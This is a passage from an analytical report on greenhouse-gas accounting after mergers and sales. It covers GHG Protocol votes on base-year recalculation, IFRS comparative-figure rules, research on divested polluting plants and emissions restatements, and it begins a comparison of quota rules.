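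The table shows how opinion on the four timing provisions developed. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #13* (2026) give the subgroup's final result, which includes answers to a survey held after the March meeting. The August column shows the full working group's vote.

| Provision | Subgroup at the March meeting (13 votes) | Subgroup after the survey (17 votes) | Full group in August (31 votes) |
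|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend recalculating in the year of the deal | 4 fully in favour, 7 opposed | 9 fully in favour, 4 opposed | 26 fully in favour, 1 opposed |
| Allow recalculation the year after | 10 fully in favour, none opposed | 12 fully in favour, 1 opposed | 26 fully in favour, none opposed |
| Recommend the all-year method | 5 fully in favour, 4 opposed | 8 fully in favour, 2 opposed | 24 fully in favour, 2 opposed |
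| Allow the pro-rata method | 5 fully in favour, 1 opposed | 7 fully in favour, 1 opposed | 23 fully in favour, 5 opposed |

(The remaining members abstained or wanted minor edits.)

On the first provision, opposition in the subgroup fell from seven votes to four while the number of voters rose, so at least three people must have changed their votes. The much larger majority in August came from a different, broader group voting on softer wording. The text in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #8* (2026) recommends same-year recalculation unless it is not feasible, for example because historical data is missing or legal restrictions limit access to data. A buyer in the position the March critics described could therefore wait without going against the recommendation. The group gave the option of waiting exactly as much full support as the first provision,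 which suggests that most members saw the two as compatible.

Waiting solves only part of the problem. Suppose a company with a base year of 2020 buys a business on 1 October 2027. For its 2027 report, it needs nine months of data from before it took over. If it waits for the 2028 report, it will have twelve months of its own data for 2028, but no more information than before about what the business emitted in 2020.

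### Estimating emissions that nobody recorded

One case the subgroup considered in September 2025 was a major acquisition where the acquired company had never compiled an inventory. The company had financial records for the base year but no activity data, such as records of fuel use.

The existing standards set no requirement for acquisitions with missing emissions records. The Corporate Standard's chapter on targets notes that the buyer will have to estimate the missing emissions, which makes the base year less reliable. Its chapter 5 allows a company to acknowledge a change without recalculating, but only in a passage about better data. The Protocol's separate scope 3 standard allows a company to choose a more recent base year after a major structural change.

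The draft for the new standard arranges these options in order. A company with activity data for the base year would calculate its emissions from them as usual. A company without enough data would work down the following list:

1. It should estimate the emissions from a proxy, meaning some related quantity that it does have records of. The draft recommends compiling a reliable inventory for a recent year and scaling it back to the base year.
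2. If it can't make a reasonable estimate, and the gap would seriously undermine the comparison, it may move its base year to a more recent one.
3. If the individual change is not significant, it may disclose the change and leave the base year alone.

None of these is required. In September 2025, 6 of 11 subgroup members wanted to make estimation compulsory wherever it was feasible. In a later poll, only 4 of 17 did, and 12 preferred a recommendation. GHG Protocol reports that in August 2026, 24 of 33 members of the full group fully supported the recommendation and the other 9 wanted only minor edits.

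As a starting point for discussion, GHG Protocol's staff rated six ways to make the estimate. GHG Protocol also records how many of 12 subgroup members considered each one suitable.

| Method | Quality of the result | Likelihood of having the data | Members in favour (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate from historical activity data | High | Low | 10 |
| Scale by a proxy such as revenue or output | Medium | High | 8 |
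| Apply the industry's average emissions per unit of revenue | Low | High | 7 |
| Compare old and new calculation methods in years that have both | Medium | Medium | 6 |
| Use similar plants as a stand-in | Medium | Medium | 5 |
| Extend the trend of recent years backwards | Medium | Medium | 5 |

Comparing old and new calculations applies only to changes of method, so it can't help after an acquisition. Some members disputed the ratings. One argued that industry averages can be quite good where a national agency publishes them, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. The staff replied that for some countries only global averages exist.

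Scaling is the most practical of these for a typical buyer, but the result depends heavily on the proxy. Suppose a company with a 2020 base year buys a brickmaker that has no emissions records for 2020. The brickmaker's first proper inventory, for 2027, shows 24,000 tonnes of emissions from 120,000 tonnes of bricks, or 0.2 tonnes per tonne of bricks. It made 90,000 tonnes of bricks in 2020, so scaling by output gives an estimate of 18,000 tonnes of emissions for that year. If revenue doubled between 2020 and 2027, partly because brick prices rose, scaling by revenue gives 12,000 tonnes.

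If the buyer's other plants emitted 100,000 tonnes in both years, its total has grown by 5.1% on the first estimate and 10.7% on the second. The subgroup's June draft gave revenue as its example of a proxy, and the August draft gives production volumes instead. Production volumes are a better example because prices, and therefore revenue, can change without any change in emissions. The August draft also includes a request, still in brackets, for the most representative proxy available.

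Scaling by output can mislead even when output is a good proxy, because it assumes that the brickmaker emitted as much per brick in 2020 as it does now. If it installed a better kiln in 2024 that cut emissions per brick by a quarter, its true figure for 2020 was 24,000 tonnes, the same as in 2027. The estimate of 18,000 tonnes would then show an increase of 6,000 tonnes that didn't happen. If the brickmaker had become less efficient, the estimate for 2020 would be too high, which would favour the buyer.

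The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, offers a partial safeguard in its guidelines for national inventories. They advise trying more than one method of filling a gap before choosing, and recording the reason for the choice. For the brickmaker, this would at least reveal the 6,000-tonne difference between the two proxies. But subgroup members warned that estimates of this kind would not meet auditors' requirements, and that the original audit of the base year would no longer be useful once the figure had changed.

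Support for scaling back from a recent inventory was weaker in the subgroup than in the full group. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #14* (2026) report that 8 of 14 members wanted to recommend it and 5 wanted to leave it optional. In August, 23 of 33 members of the full group fully supported the recommendation and one opposed it.

Scaling works tolerably for a factory, whose emissions tend to follow its output, but it would work badly for an AI lab's training compute. A lab may do one very large training run in one year and none in the next, so neither its revenue nor its compute total for a recent year is a good guide to its compute in an earlier year. If a lab had lost its logs, a compute ledger would have to use other direct evidence, such as bills for rented chips.

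### Starting again from a new base year

If no reasonable estimate is possible, the company may choose a more recent base year. This makes the comparison consistent again but shortens the period it covers. Suppose a company has cut its emissions from 100,000 tonnes in 2020 to 80,000 in 2027, and then merges with one that emits 60,000 tonnes and has no usable records for earlier years. If it makes 2027 its new base year, its baseline becomes 140,000 tonnes and the comparison no longer includes its 20% cut.

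A company whose emissions had risen to 120,000 tonnes would also no longer show its increase, and it might prefer that. The draft limits the option to cases where an estimate isn't possible, but the company would be the first to judge whether an estimate is reasonable. For this reason, some subgroup members thought a new base year should be a last resort and the company should have to pick the earliest year with reliable data.

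The full group was nevertheless comfortable with the option, and 25 of 33 members fully supported it. A separate proposal would have companies report whether and why they have changed their base year since their last report. Of 34 members, 23 would require this and the other 11 would recommend it. Someone reading only the latest report would then at least know that an earlier comparison existed.

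A company that changes the base year for its inventory can keep its existing target, because the draft allows the two to have different base years. For example, it could track its emissions from 2027 and keep a promise to cut them by 30% from 2020. But it would still need a 2020 figure for the company it had merged with, which it had been unable to estimate.

### Leaving the base year uncorrected

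Companies can disclose that they did not recalculate, an option the secretariat called the most controversial in the subgroup. Critics said that it makes avoiding recalculation too easy and leaves companies with an inconsistent series of figures. Its defenders wanted companies to be able to concentrate on the changes that matter most. When the subgroup voted in September 2025, 5 of 10 members opposed keeping the option for structural changes and 3 were in favour.

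By August 2026, 22 of 33 members of the full group fully supported a narrower version of it, and 3 were opposed. The draft now allows it only where the individual change is not significant, and the secretariat presented it as a last resort. A company that used it for several small purchases would still have to add them up.

The narrower wording leaves some cases uncovered. Suppose a company with a 5% threshold buys a business equal to 6% of its base-year emissions, for which it can make no reasonable estimate. The change is over the threshold, so the company can't use the option for insignificant changes. But a 6% gap may not undermine the comparison enough to justify a new base year. Under a decision tree that accompanies the draft, by contrast, companies set a new base year only for changes well above the threshold and disclose the rest, so this company would disclose the purchase and keep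 its base year.

One member proposed in August that the first question in the decision tree should be whether the change is significant. This would exclude changes below the threshold at the start and make clear that the disclosure option was meant for cases like this one.

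## Recalculated history and history as first reported

When a company recalculates its base year, it changes a figure that it has already published. In financial accounts, by contrast, last year's revenue stays as it was if the company buys a subsidiary this year. IFRS S2, the international climate disclosure standard, similarly does not require companies to adjust last year's emissions after buying or selling a subsidiary.

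The two rules give different results for the companies in Appendix E, where A buys B halfway through year 2.

| A's emissions (tonnes) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculated, all-year method | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| As first reported | 10 | 11 | 13 |

Between years 2 and 3, emissions rise by 8% in the recalculated series and by 18% in the series as first reported. The two figures for year 2 differ by the tonne that B emitted from January to June, before A owned it.

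A company can follow both rules in one report because the IFRS rule covers the comparative figure, the previous period's number printed beside the current one, while GHG Protocol's rule covers the base year. If A met both requirements and did nothing more, its year 3 report would show 11 tonnes for year 1, 11 for year 2 and 13 for year 3. Emissions would seem to have stayed flat and then jumped, although both series in the table rise every year.

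### How the IFRS staff reached their answer

In 2024, the implementation group of the IFRS Foundation's International Sustainability Standards Board received a question about what last year's figures should include after a company buys or sells a subsidiary. The staff's analysis, *Application of the requirements on comparative information* (2024), starts from paragraph 70 of IFRS S1, the Board's standard of general requirements and the companion to its IFRS S2. That paragraph requires a company to give last year's number for every amount it discloses this year, unless another of the Board's standards permits or requires otherwise. It does not specify which businesses last year's number should cover.

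The staff therefore turned to the IFRS S1 rule that a company's sustainability disclosures must cover the same "reporting entity" as its financial statements. For a corporate group, that means the parent and its subsidiaries. The Board wanted investors to be able to connect the two sets of information. For example, if a new subsidiary brings an environmental risk and the accounts record a liability for it, readers should be able to see that the risk and the liability are related.

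Last year's financial statements describe the group as it was last year. The staff concluded that last year's emissions figure must cover the same group, so the figure excludes a subsidiary bought this year and includes one sold this year.

Chapter 5 of the Corporate Standard, however, seems to require the opposite. IFRS S2 requires companies to measure their emissions in accordance with the Corporate Standard, but only where the two standards do not conflict. The staff read this requirement as covering only measurement. On that reading, companies use the Corporate Standard to calculate a year's emissions and sort them into scopes, but the IFRS standards determine which figures they must disclose. Since IFRS S2 has no rule on comparative figures, the general rule in IFRS S1 applies.

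The IFRS Foundation's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Disclosure requirements applying IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2025), a set of educational questions and answers, repeats this conclusion. It also gives another example of a Corporate Standard disclosure rule that IFRS S2 does not include, the requirement that companies report carbon dioxide from burning biomass separately.

The distinction between measurement and disclosure works well for deals. After buying B, A calculates each plant's emissions as before and only has to decide whether to include B's emissions in its figure. The distinction works less well for changes of method, which chapter 5 also covers and which clearly concern measurement. However, IFRS S1 has a similar rule for estimates. If a company learns something new about the circumstances behind last year's estimate, it must revise the figure, disclose the difference and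 explain the reason, unless this is impracticable. Companies that follow the IFRS standards therefore correct past figures when they learn more about what they emitted, but not because they have bought or sold the source of the emissions.

The IFRS Foundation's *Summary of Transition Implementation Group on IFRS S1 and IFRS S2 meeting* (2024) reports that the implementation group agreed with the staff. The members discussed a subsidiary that a corporate group sells three months into the year. Suppose the subsidiary emits a steady 12,000 tonnes a year and the rest of the corporate group 88,000. The corporate group reports 100,000 tonnes for the year before the sale, 91,000 for the year of the sale and 88,000 for the year after. Its reported emissions fall by 12% over two years, although no plant has reduced its emissions. Under the all-year method, the recalculated figure would be 88,000 tonnes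 in every year.

A purchase doesn't always change the reported emissions. A company that ran a plant before buying it may already have counted all the plant's emissions. If the new subsidiary used to be a supplier, last year's scope 3 figure may already include its emissions.

If the required figures are not enough for investors to understand how a deal affects the company's prospects, the company must also disclose any other material information. The staff paper did not address progress against targets, so a company can leave its comparative figure unchanged and still recalculate the base year for its target.

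### Comparability and responsibility

The argument for recalculation runs as follows:

1. Readers compare two years to find out whether a company's operations emit more or less than they used to.
2. A change of owner does not in itself change what an operation emits.
3. A comparison that shifts when an operation changes owner therefore misleads those readers.
4. Counting the same operations in both years prevents this.

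The argument for leaving the figures as first reported has a different starting point:

1. A company is responsible for the emissions of the operations it controls, for as long as it controls them.
2. Last year it did not control the subsidiary it has just bought, and it did control the one it has just sold.
3. Last year's figure should therefore exclude the new subsidiary and include the sold one.
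4. A later deal does not change who was in control last year, so it gives no reason to change the figure.

Recalculated figures measure how a fixed set of operations has performed, while first-reported figures record what the company controlled and was responsible for at the time. There are valid arguments for using either, and the choice depends mainly on what the reader wants to know.

The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #10* (2025) lists feedback that some users care more about a company's exposure to climate-related risk at a given time than about its performance. Suppose a government taxes emissions at $50 a tonne and charges whoever controls the source. A pays $550 for year 2 and $650 for year 3. The recalculated figure of 12 tonnes for year 2 would imply a bill of $600, which A never received.

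Some readers who care about performance may want something narrower than recalculated history. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #10* (2025), a member of the subgroup on base years suggested that outsiders may be less interested in how an acquired company performed in the past than in what the buyer does to reduce its emissions. The same discussion noted that acquired companies often have much worse data than their buyers, and that adding poor data to a good series can distort it. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #7* (2025), a member argued that as a fixed base year ages, it becomes less relevant, and recalculating it takes more work and gives a less certain result.

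Readers will compare first-reported figures from different years, even when the figures aren't comparable. A company that always counts what it controls is using a consistent method, but it may be counting different operations each year. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #3* (2025) distinguish consistency, which applies to methods, from comparability, which applies to the resulting information. Consistent methods help make information comparable, but they aren't enough if the company itself has changed.

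First-reported emissions work better when divided by revenue, because both figures then cover the same months of B. With the earlier sales figures of $110 million in year 2 and $120 million in year 3, A's first-reported emissions rise from 0.100 to 0.108 tonnes per million dollars. The increase is real, because B's emissions grew and its sales did not. Dividing recalculated emissions by the same sales gives 0.109 for year 2, so A seems to have improved slightly in year 3.

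Adding up a company's first-reported figures also gives the total emissions from operations while the company controlled them. For A, that total is 34 tonnes over three years. The recalculated figures add up to 36 because they include 2 tonnes that B emitted before A bought it. If B's former owner also keeps those 2 tonnes on its record, adding the two companies' totals counts them twice. The choice between the two histories would also matter under a cumulative cap on training compute, because a buyer's total would include the compute a lab used under its previous owner only if the history were recalculated.

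### The company that cleans up a plant and then sells it

Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020, its base year, of which 40,000 came from one plant. By 2025 it has spent heavily on new equipment and cut the plant's emissions to 10,000 tonnes. It sells the plant on 1 January 2026. Its other operations emit 60,000 tonnes every year. The table compares this company with one that sells the same plant without first cutting the plant's emissions.

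| Emissions (tonnes) | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported, plant cleaned up before the sale | 100,000 | 70,000 | 60,000 |
| As first reported, plant sold without a clean-up | 100,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Recalculated after the sale, in either case | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The company that cleaned up its plant could show a 30% cut in its 2025 report, but after recalculation a year later it can show none. The buyer adds 40,000 tonnes to its 2020 figure and 10,000 to its current inventory, and so reports as its own a 30,000-tonne reduction that the seller made.

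The first-reported figures are not much fairer if a reader compares only 2020 and 2026, because both companies then show a 40% cut. The company that cleaned up its plant gets credit for the 10,000 tonnes the plant still emits, and the other company gets credit despite doing nothing. Only the 2025 figures show which company reduced its emissions.

In January 2026, a member of GHG Protocol's working group asked whether a company that sells an emissions-intensive business has to recalculate its base-year emissions. The secretariat replied that it does, because the sale moves the emissions outside the company's boundary without eliminating them. According to *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #5* (2026), the member thought this could be inconsistent with how companies report their climate transition plans under IFRS S2. Another member suggested that such sales could be part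 of a net-zero strategy.

The secretariat's reply is a good answer to the company that sold its plant without a clean-up, since all 40,000 tonnes moved to the buyer. (Whether emissions usually stay that high under a new owner is a separate empirical question.) It is a weaker answer to the company that cleaned up first, because only 10,000 tonnes moved and the other 30,000 had stopped, yet recalculation removes both amounts from the seller's record.

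In August the secretariat answered the lost-credit objection by saying that claims about investment in reductions may belong outside the inventory. This fits its statement to the subgroup in March 2026, reported by GHG Protocol, that measuring the effect of a particular action requires consequential accounting. That method compares actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the action. The clean-up would count as a reduction of 30,000 tonnes a year if the plant would otherwise have continued to emit 40,000, and as a smaller one if a new law would have forced some of the reduction anyway.

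A consequential estimate is the better measure of what the investment achieved. But a seller may want to claim only that its plant emitted 40,000 tonnes in 2020 and 10,000 in 2025. Its original records are enough to support that, without an estimate of what might have happened.

### Publishing both figures

One remedy is to publish the original figures beside the recalculated ones. The Corporate Standard requires only the recalculated base-year figure. It allows a company to report its original figures and recalculated figures for the years in between, but does not recommend doing so.

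The Global Reporting Initiative's climate standard, GRI 102, requires a company that has recalculated its base year to disclose the previous figure as well. Each company in the example would then report both the original 100,000 tonnes and the recalculated 60,000 tonnes for 2020. Readers would learn that 40,000 tonnes had been removed from the base year, but they would still need the 2025 figure to tell the companies apart.

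Many companies do not provide such figures. In 2023, 10,895 companies gave their scope 1 emissions for the reporting year in public responses to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies. Only 43% also gave a figure for at least one earlier year. GHG Protocol notes that CDP's form does not indicate whether those earlier figures are original or recalculated.

The working group has moved towards recommending that companies publish their original figures. In the subgroup, 13 of 16 members supported a recommendation to report them for earlier years relevant to the company's reporting objectives, and 3 opposed it. In the full group, 31 of 50 supported it and 15 opposed it. This was the least popular of four proposals on which past figures to report. The most popular, supported by 45 of 50, was to recommend that companies with active targets publish figures relevant to those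 targets, such as recalculated emissions for the target's base year.

The words "relevant to reporting objectives" would leave companies a lot of choice about which years to report. A company that had sold its plant without reducing the plant's emissions could publish its original figures for 2020 and 2026, leave out 2025 and point to a 40% cut. In an early poll, 4 of 9 subgroup members wanted any such provision to cover every year since the base year, which would prevent companies from leaving out years in this way.

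A subgroup member who worried about companies gaming their figures proposed breaking the figures down by business unit instead, particularly for acquired businesses. If the seller in the example reported the plant on its own line, that line would show 40,000 tonnes in 2020 and 10,000 in 2025. The recalculated total could stay at 60,000, and readers could see both the clean-up and the sale.

Reporting the original figures should take little work, because the company has already calculated and published them. Recalculating the years between the base year and the current year takes much more. If a company with a 2015 base year buys a business in 2023, it needs the business's 2015 emissions to meet the current requirement, and also its emissions for 2016 through 2022 to produce a complete series. Members who objected to the extra work therefore had a stronger case against the full recalculated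 series than against publishing the original figures.

A report with two figures for the same year is also harder to read, and some companies would have to justify any omission to their auditors, who often treat the Standard's recommendations as requirements. One member thought that detailed figures on each change would make reports too complicated and that explanatory footnotes were enough.

In March 2026, the subgroup considered a stricter rule, modelled on GHG Protocol's standard for land use and carbon removals. The rule would require companies to disclose any recalculation, give their reasons and compare the updated values with the original ones. Of 14 members, 4 fully supported the rule, 6 supported it with minor edits, 3 opposed it and 1 abstained. Some opponents would have accepted it as a recommendation.

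When a company recalculates often, it isn't obvious which value counts as the original. Suppose a company first reports 100,000 tonnes for its base year, raises this to 106,000 after several acquisitions, and later raises it to 110,000. A report that compares only the latest two figures would show an adjustment of 4,000 tonnes and omit the 100,000 first reported. One member proposed that companies name the earlier report each figure comes from and keep the base-year emissions they first reported as a permanent point of reference.

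## Emissions that change owner without falling

The GHG Protocol secretariat's statement that a sale moves emissions without eliminating them is a factual claim that researchers can test. Critics of such sales go further, saying that sellers report lower emissions, that the plants they sell pollute as much as before, and that the buyers disclose less or face less pressure to clean up. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a drop in the seller's total doesn't show that the plant still pollutes, because the total would fall by the same amount if the buyer shut the plant down.

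### Sellers' totals after the Paris Agreement

*Out of Sight, out of Mind* (Berg, Ma and Streitz, 2023) compared large emitters with less prominent public firms before and after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. The large emitters' emissions fell by around 11–15% relative to those of the other firms, mostly through divestments, in which they sold polluting assets rather than closing them. They became 9 percentage points more likely to divest such assets, an increase of over 75%. The study found no evidence that they did more to cut emissions in other ways.

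In a 2024 version of their paper, Berg and colleagues describe the sellers as large, mainly European firms under growing pressure from investors. They estimate that divestments after the Paris Agreement moved 369 million tonnes of emissions to new owners, shifting polluting assets from Europe to the rest of the world.

The comparison may exaggerate how far the sellers' own emissions fell. If one of the less prominent firms bought a plant from a large emitter, emissions would fall in the large emitters' group and rise in the other, and the difference between the two changes would count the plant's emissions twice. A fall in the seller's total also doesn't show what the plant emitted after the sale.

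Altiorem, a library of research on sustainable finance, summarises a study which found that companies with environmentally minded shareholders were more likely to cut production at their dirtiest plants, but no more likely to sell high-emission facilities. This is compatible with research finding that pressure leads to sales, because a firm can be large and prominent without having many such shareholders.

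### What happens at the plants

Researchers need data from before and after a plant's sale to find out whether the sale changes its pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency collects such data in its Toxics Release Inventory. Industrial plants must report their releases of more than 600 toxic chemicals if they have at least 10 employees, are in a listed industry and exceed certain quantities, whether their owner is public or private.

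Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, used this inventory to study US firms' sales of polluting plants. Their sample covers 888 deals and 1,105 plants between 2000 and 2020. They compared the change in pollution at each sold plant with the change over the same period at plants in the same industry and state that were never for sale or never found a buyer.

Duchin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, either in total releases or in releases relative to production. Buyers did not recycle or treat more of the waste. The buyers' and sellers' other plants did not become cleaner either, so the sellers were not keeping the plants they knew how to clean up. The sold plants stayed open as long as the others, so the sellers were not getting rid of plants near the end of their lives.

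The study measures toxic chemicals, and greenhouse gases could behave differently. For example, a filter that captures toxic dust doesn't reduce the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. But if neither total toxic releases nor toxic releases per unit of production changed, production probably didn't change much. A plant that makes the same amount of the same product usually burns about as much fuel, unless the new owner replaces the equipment.

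An average of zero is also compatible with buyers cleaning up some plants and neglecting others. The median release of one chemical by one plant in a year is 483 pounds, but the mean is 16,893, because a few plants release very large amounts. Duchin and colleagues calculate that they could have detected an effect of about 2–3% of a standard deviation, but with data this uneven, that could still be a large change for an ordinary plant. The main sample leaves out private equity firms and other financial buyers, although adding them did not change the result.

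There is less direct evidence on greenhouse gases. *Transferred Emissions*, a report by Malek, Baxter and colleagues, includes case studies of three oil and gas sales commissioned by the Environmental Defense Fund, a US environmental group. In January 2021, Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold the Umuechem oil field in Nigeria to Trans-Niger Oil and Gas, a private-equity-backed company with no climate commitments. Average weekly flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at the well, more than quadrupled after the sale, according to the Environmental Defense Fund. Flaring also rose after Oasis Petroleum sold its wells in the Delaware Basin in Texas to another private-equity-backed company.

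In the remaining case, Apache sold about 2,100 Texas wells to Slant Operating in July 2021. Of these, 859 were inactive, and inactive wells can leak methane until someone plugs them. At its past rate, Slant would need over 120 years to plug them. Apache had been plugging 169 wells a year in the region, so it could have finished in about five years if it had plugged only these. This is a projection of future leaks, whereas the flaring figures come from satellite or regulatory records.

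Malek and colleagues chose the cases partly for data quality, from deals they had already classed as risky, and say the cases are not representative. They also did not compare the fields with similar ones that kept the same owner. Flaring can rise because a field produces more oil, and the old owner might have increased production too. The cases are good evidence that emissions can rise after a sale, but the much larger study of toxic releases gives no reason to think that they usually do.

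### Who buys polluting assets

Buyers of polluting plants tend to face less scrutiny than sellers, but the differences are modest. Duchin and colleagues found that buyers were 7.9 percentage points more likely than sellers to be private companies, 5.1 points less likely to have a rating for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and 4.8 points more likely to have had no recent environmental incident. Many polluting plants still went to public, rated companies. Sales of non-polluting assets showed no clear pattern of this kind.

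Bad publicity about a firm's environmental record nearly doubled its likelihood of selling a polluting plant, but had no such effect on sales of other assets. After a sale, firms were about 12 percentage points more likely to promote their environmental performance on calls with investors, and their ESG ratings rose. Many buyers were already the seller's suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, so the seller could often keep using the plant's output.

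Malek and colleagues examined almost 3,000 deals for oil and gas fields and wells worldwide from 2017 to 2021. Public companies sold to private ones in 886 deals, compared with 541 in the other direction. The share of deals in which the buyer lacked a climate commitment that the seller had, such as a net-zero target or a promise to end routine flaring, rose from about 10% in 2018 to 15% in 2021. By value, it rose from 15% to 30%. But most deals were between companies with no such commitments.

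The trend is less certain than it appears from these figures, because Malek and colleagues applied the commitments that companies had in early 2022 to every deal since 2017. A seller that adopted a net-zero target in 2021 therefore counts as committed in its 2018 deals. This method prevents the spread of new pledges from creating a trend by itself. But a company that sold assets in 2018 and no longer existed in 2022 may have had no commitments to record, which would make the early share too low.

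The deal counts also don't measure emissions or disclosure directly. Malek and colleagues treat a move into private ownership as a risk because private companies generally publish less. A commitment, likewise, does not guarantee action. The counts support the claim that many assets move to owners with less public accountability, but they can't show how those owners run the assets.

### A buyer that publishes nothing

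Suppose a public company emits 100,000 tonnes in its base year, including 40,000 from one mill. It sells the mill to a private company that publishes no inventory. The seller's other plants keep emitting 60,000 tonnes, while the mill's emissions rise to 50,000 under the new owner.

| What the figures cover | Base year (tonnes) | After the sale (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, as first reported | 100,000 | 60,000 | −40% |
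| Seller, recalculated | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0% |
| Everything, including the mill | 100,000 | 110,000 | +10% |

Recalculation removes the false 40% cut from the seller's figures. The buyer does not publish an inventory under the same rules, so nobody reports the mill's 10,000-tonne increase in emissions. The seller's recalculated figures are accurate, but an investor who adds up every company's published inventory will still miss the mill's emissions.

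No rule about the seller's base year can fix this, because the seller no longer controls the mill and may have no right to its data. A compute ledger would have the same gap if a developer sold a lab to a firm outside the agreement.

If the seller keeps buying the mill's steel, the mill's emissions belong in the seller's scope 3 figure. Duchin and colleagues recommend that regulators and rating agencies look at pollution along the whole supply chain for this reason. That works only while the two companies trade. Plant-level registers, such as the Toxics Release Inventory for chemicals, work whether or not they trade, and some legal duties stay with a plant whoever owns it.

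Governments can also bring private companies into the reporting system. California's disclosure law, signed in 2023, requires public and private companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions. The Harvard Kennedy School reports that the law will affect nearly 2,600 companies. It does not cover small private operators, which are among the buyers that most worry critics of oil and gas sales.

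Sellers could deal with the problem by contract. In January 2023, the Environmental Defense Fund and Ceres, a group that works with investors on environmental issues, published principles for oil and gas deals. Under these principles, sellers would require buyers to continue existing plans to reduce emissions, as Holland (2023) reported for S&P Global. In shareholder proposals, the group As You Sow has asked Chevron and ExxonMobil to report whether the buyers of their assets disclose emissions or have targets. According to As You Sow's *Transferred Emissions*, neither company publishes enough information for investors to tell whether emissions rise after it sells assets.

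### How often companies revise past figures

All of this assumes that sellers recalculate. Companies do often change their past emissions figures. Cohen and Rouen (2025) examined 900 disclosures from 276 of the largest US firms and found that the firms later restated 60% of them. Compared with the restated figures, the originals were more often too low than too high, and the understatements were on average more than twice as large as the overstatements.

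The published version of the study covers 724 companies from the S&P 500 index between 2010 and 2024. Harvey (2025), in *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*, reports that the companies later revised 58% of their estimates, usually upwards. In a summary, Cohen and Rouen report that 74% of companies made revisions.

After a company buys another, recalculation raises its past emissions figures, so an upward revision doesn't necessarily mean the first figure was wrong. Rouen told OneStop ESG that the study compared the figures companies first reported with those they later published for the same years. That comparison alone can't distinguish a corrected mistake from a proper recalculation.

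A narrower definition gives a much lower rate. *Emissions Restatements after the SEC's Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures* (Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, 2025) counts only changes of at least 5% to scope 1 emissions in the CDP responses of 439 public and 108 private US firms from 2011 to 2023. Public firms made such a restatement in 5.2% of the years studied and private firms in 2.2%. Among public firms, upward restatements were slightly more common than downward ones (3.0% of years against 2.4%) and larger, with a median of about 22% against 12%.

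The restatement rate rose from an average of 2.6% before 2021 to 12.2% in 2021–2023 for public firms, and from 1.7% to 4.1% for private firms. Aobdia and colleagues attribute the difference to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies and in March 2021 asked for comments on climate disclosure. The results were similar when they left out restatements that firms blamed on mergers and acquisitions, although only some firms had given a reason. The increase therefore probably reflects companies checking their numbers more carefully, rather than an increase in deals.

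These rates can't measure how often companies follow the recalculation rule, because a company can comply by revising only its base year and may publish the new figure outside its CDP response.

Deloitte found that 46 FTSE 100 companies restated sustainability figures in 2024, and that 89% of the restatements concerned greenhouse gases. According to FM magazine's *Sustainability disclosures*, 44% came from changes of method and 29% from errors. If each restatement had a single cause, mergers, sales and all other causes together accounted for only about 27%.

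### Whether companies recalculate after their own deals

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?* (Gipper, Sampson and Shi, 2026), which found that the same firm is more likely to restate its past emissions in years when it merges, and less likely in years when it divests, than in other years. Their summary of the research does not give the size of either effect.

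A company can appear to cut emissions if it raises its base-year emissions when it buys plants but doesn't lower them when it sells plants. Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in its base year and still does. It buys a plant that emits a steady 20,000 tonnes a year and correctly raises its base-year figure to 120,000. It then sells a different plant that also emits a steady 20,000 tonnes a year, but leaves the base-year figure unchanged. Its current emissions are back to 100,000 tonnes, so it reports a cut of 16.7%, although no plant has reduced its emissions. If it had also adjusted for the sale, its base-year figure would be 100,000 tonnes and the reported cut would be zero.

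Gipper and colleagues interpret the pattern as selective use of the rules. Missing data can't easily explain it, because a seller already has the records of the plant it sells, while a buyer often has to reconstruct them. If data were the main obstacle, companies would restate more readily after sales than after purchases. Deal size is a more plausible innocent explanation. If companies tend to buy large businesses and sell small ones, a larger share of their purchases than of their sales will exceed the significance threshold.

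Outside checks may not be enough to stop selective reporting. In their main analysis of 896 public firms from 2012 to 2021, Gipper and colleagues found that firms underreported their direct emissions in the four years after a climate controversy. Outside checks reduced this underreporting only when the board also oversaw the reporting. More encouragingly, Aobdia and colleagues found that public firms with verified emissions made fewer and smaller upward restatements after the SEC's request.

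No published study appears to have checked whether companies followed their own written recalculation policies after each deal. A researcher would need each company's recalculation threshold and the base-year emissions of every business it bought or sold. The Corporate Standard requires companies to disclose the threshold, but not the emissions for each deal.

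## Legal quotas when operators merge or split

A company that buys a mill can recalculate its base-year emissions to include the mill, which gives readers of its emissions report a fair comparison over time. If the mill is under a legal limit, the rules must also determine who holds its allowance afterwards and who answers for any debt or breach from before the sale.

A buyer can inherit a business's entitlement to quota without its liabilities, or the reverse. The entitlement is a right to future quota based on the business's past activity, while a liability is an obligation such as a duty to give back allowances that the old operator should never have had.

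Several climate laws contain explicit rules for quotas when operators merge or split. The EU Emissions Trading System gives free emission allowances to industrial sites. The EU and the United States also limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases used mainly as refrigerants, and lower the limit in steps.

| Quota | What earns it | What happens when a business changes hands | How newcomers get a quota |
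|---|---|---|---|
| Free allowances in the EU Emissions Trading System | A site's past output | The history stays with the equipment | From a reserve, first come, first served |
| EU quota to sell HFCs | A company's past sales | The history can pass to the successor | An equal share of a reserve |
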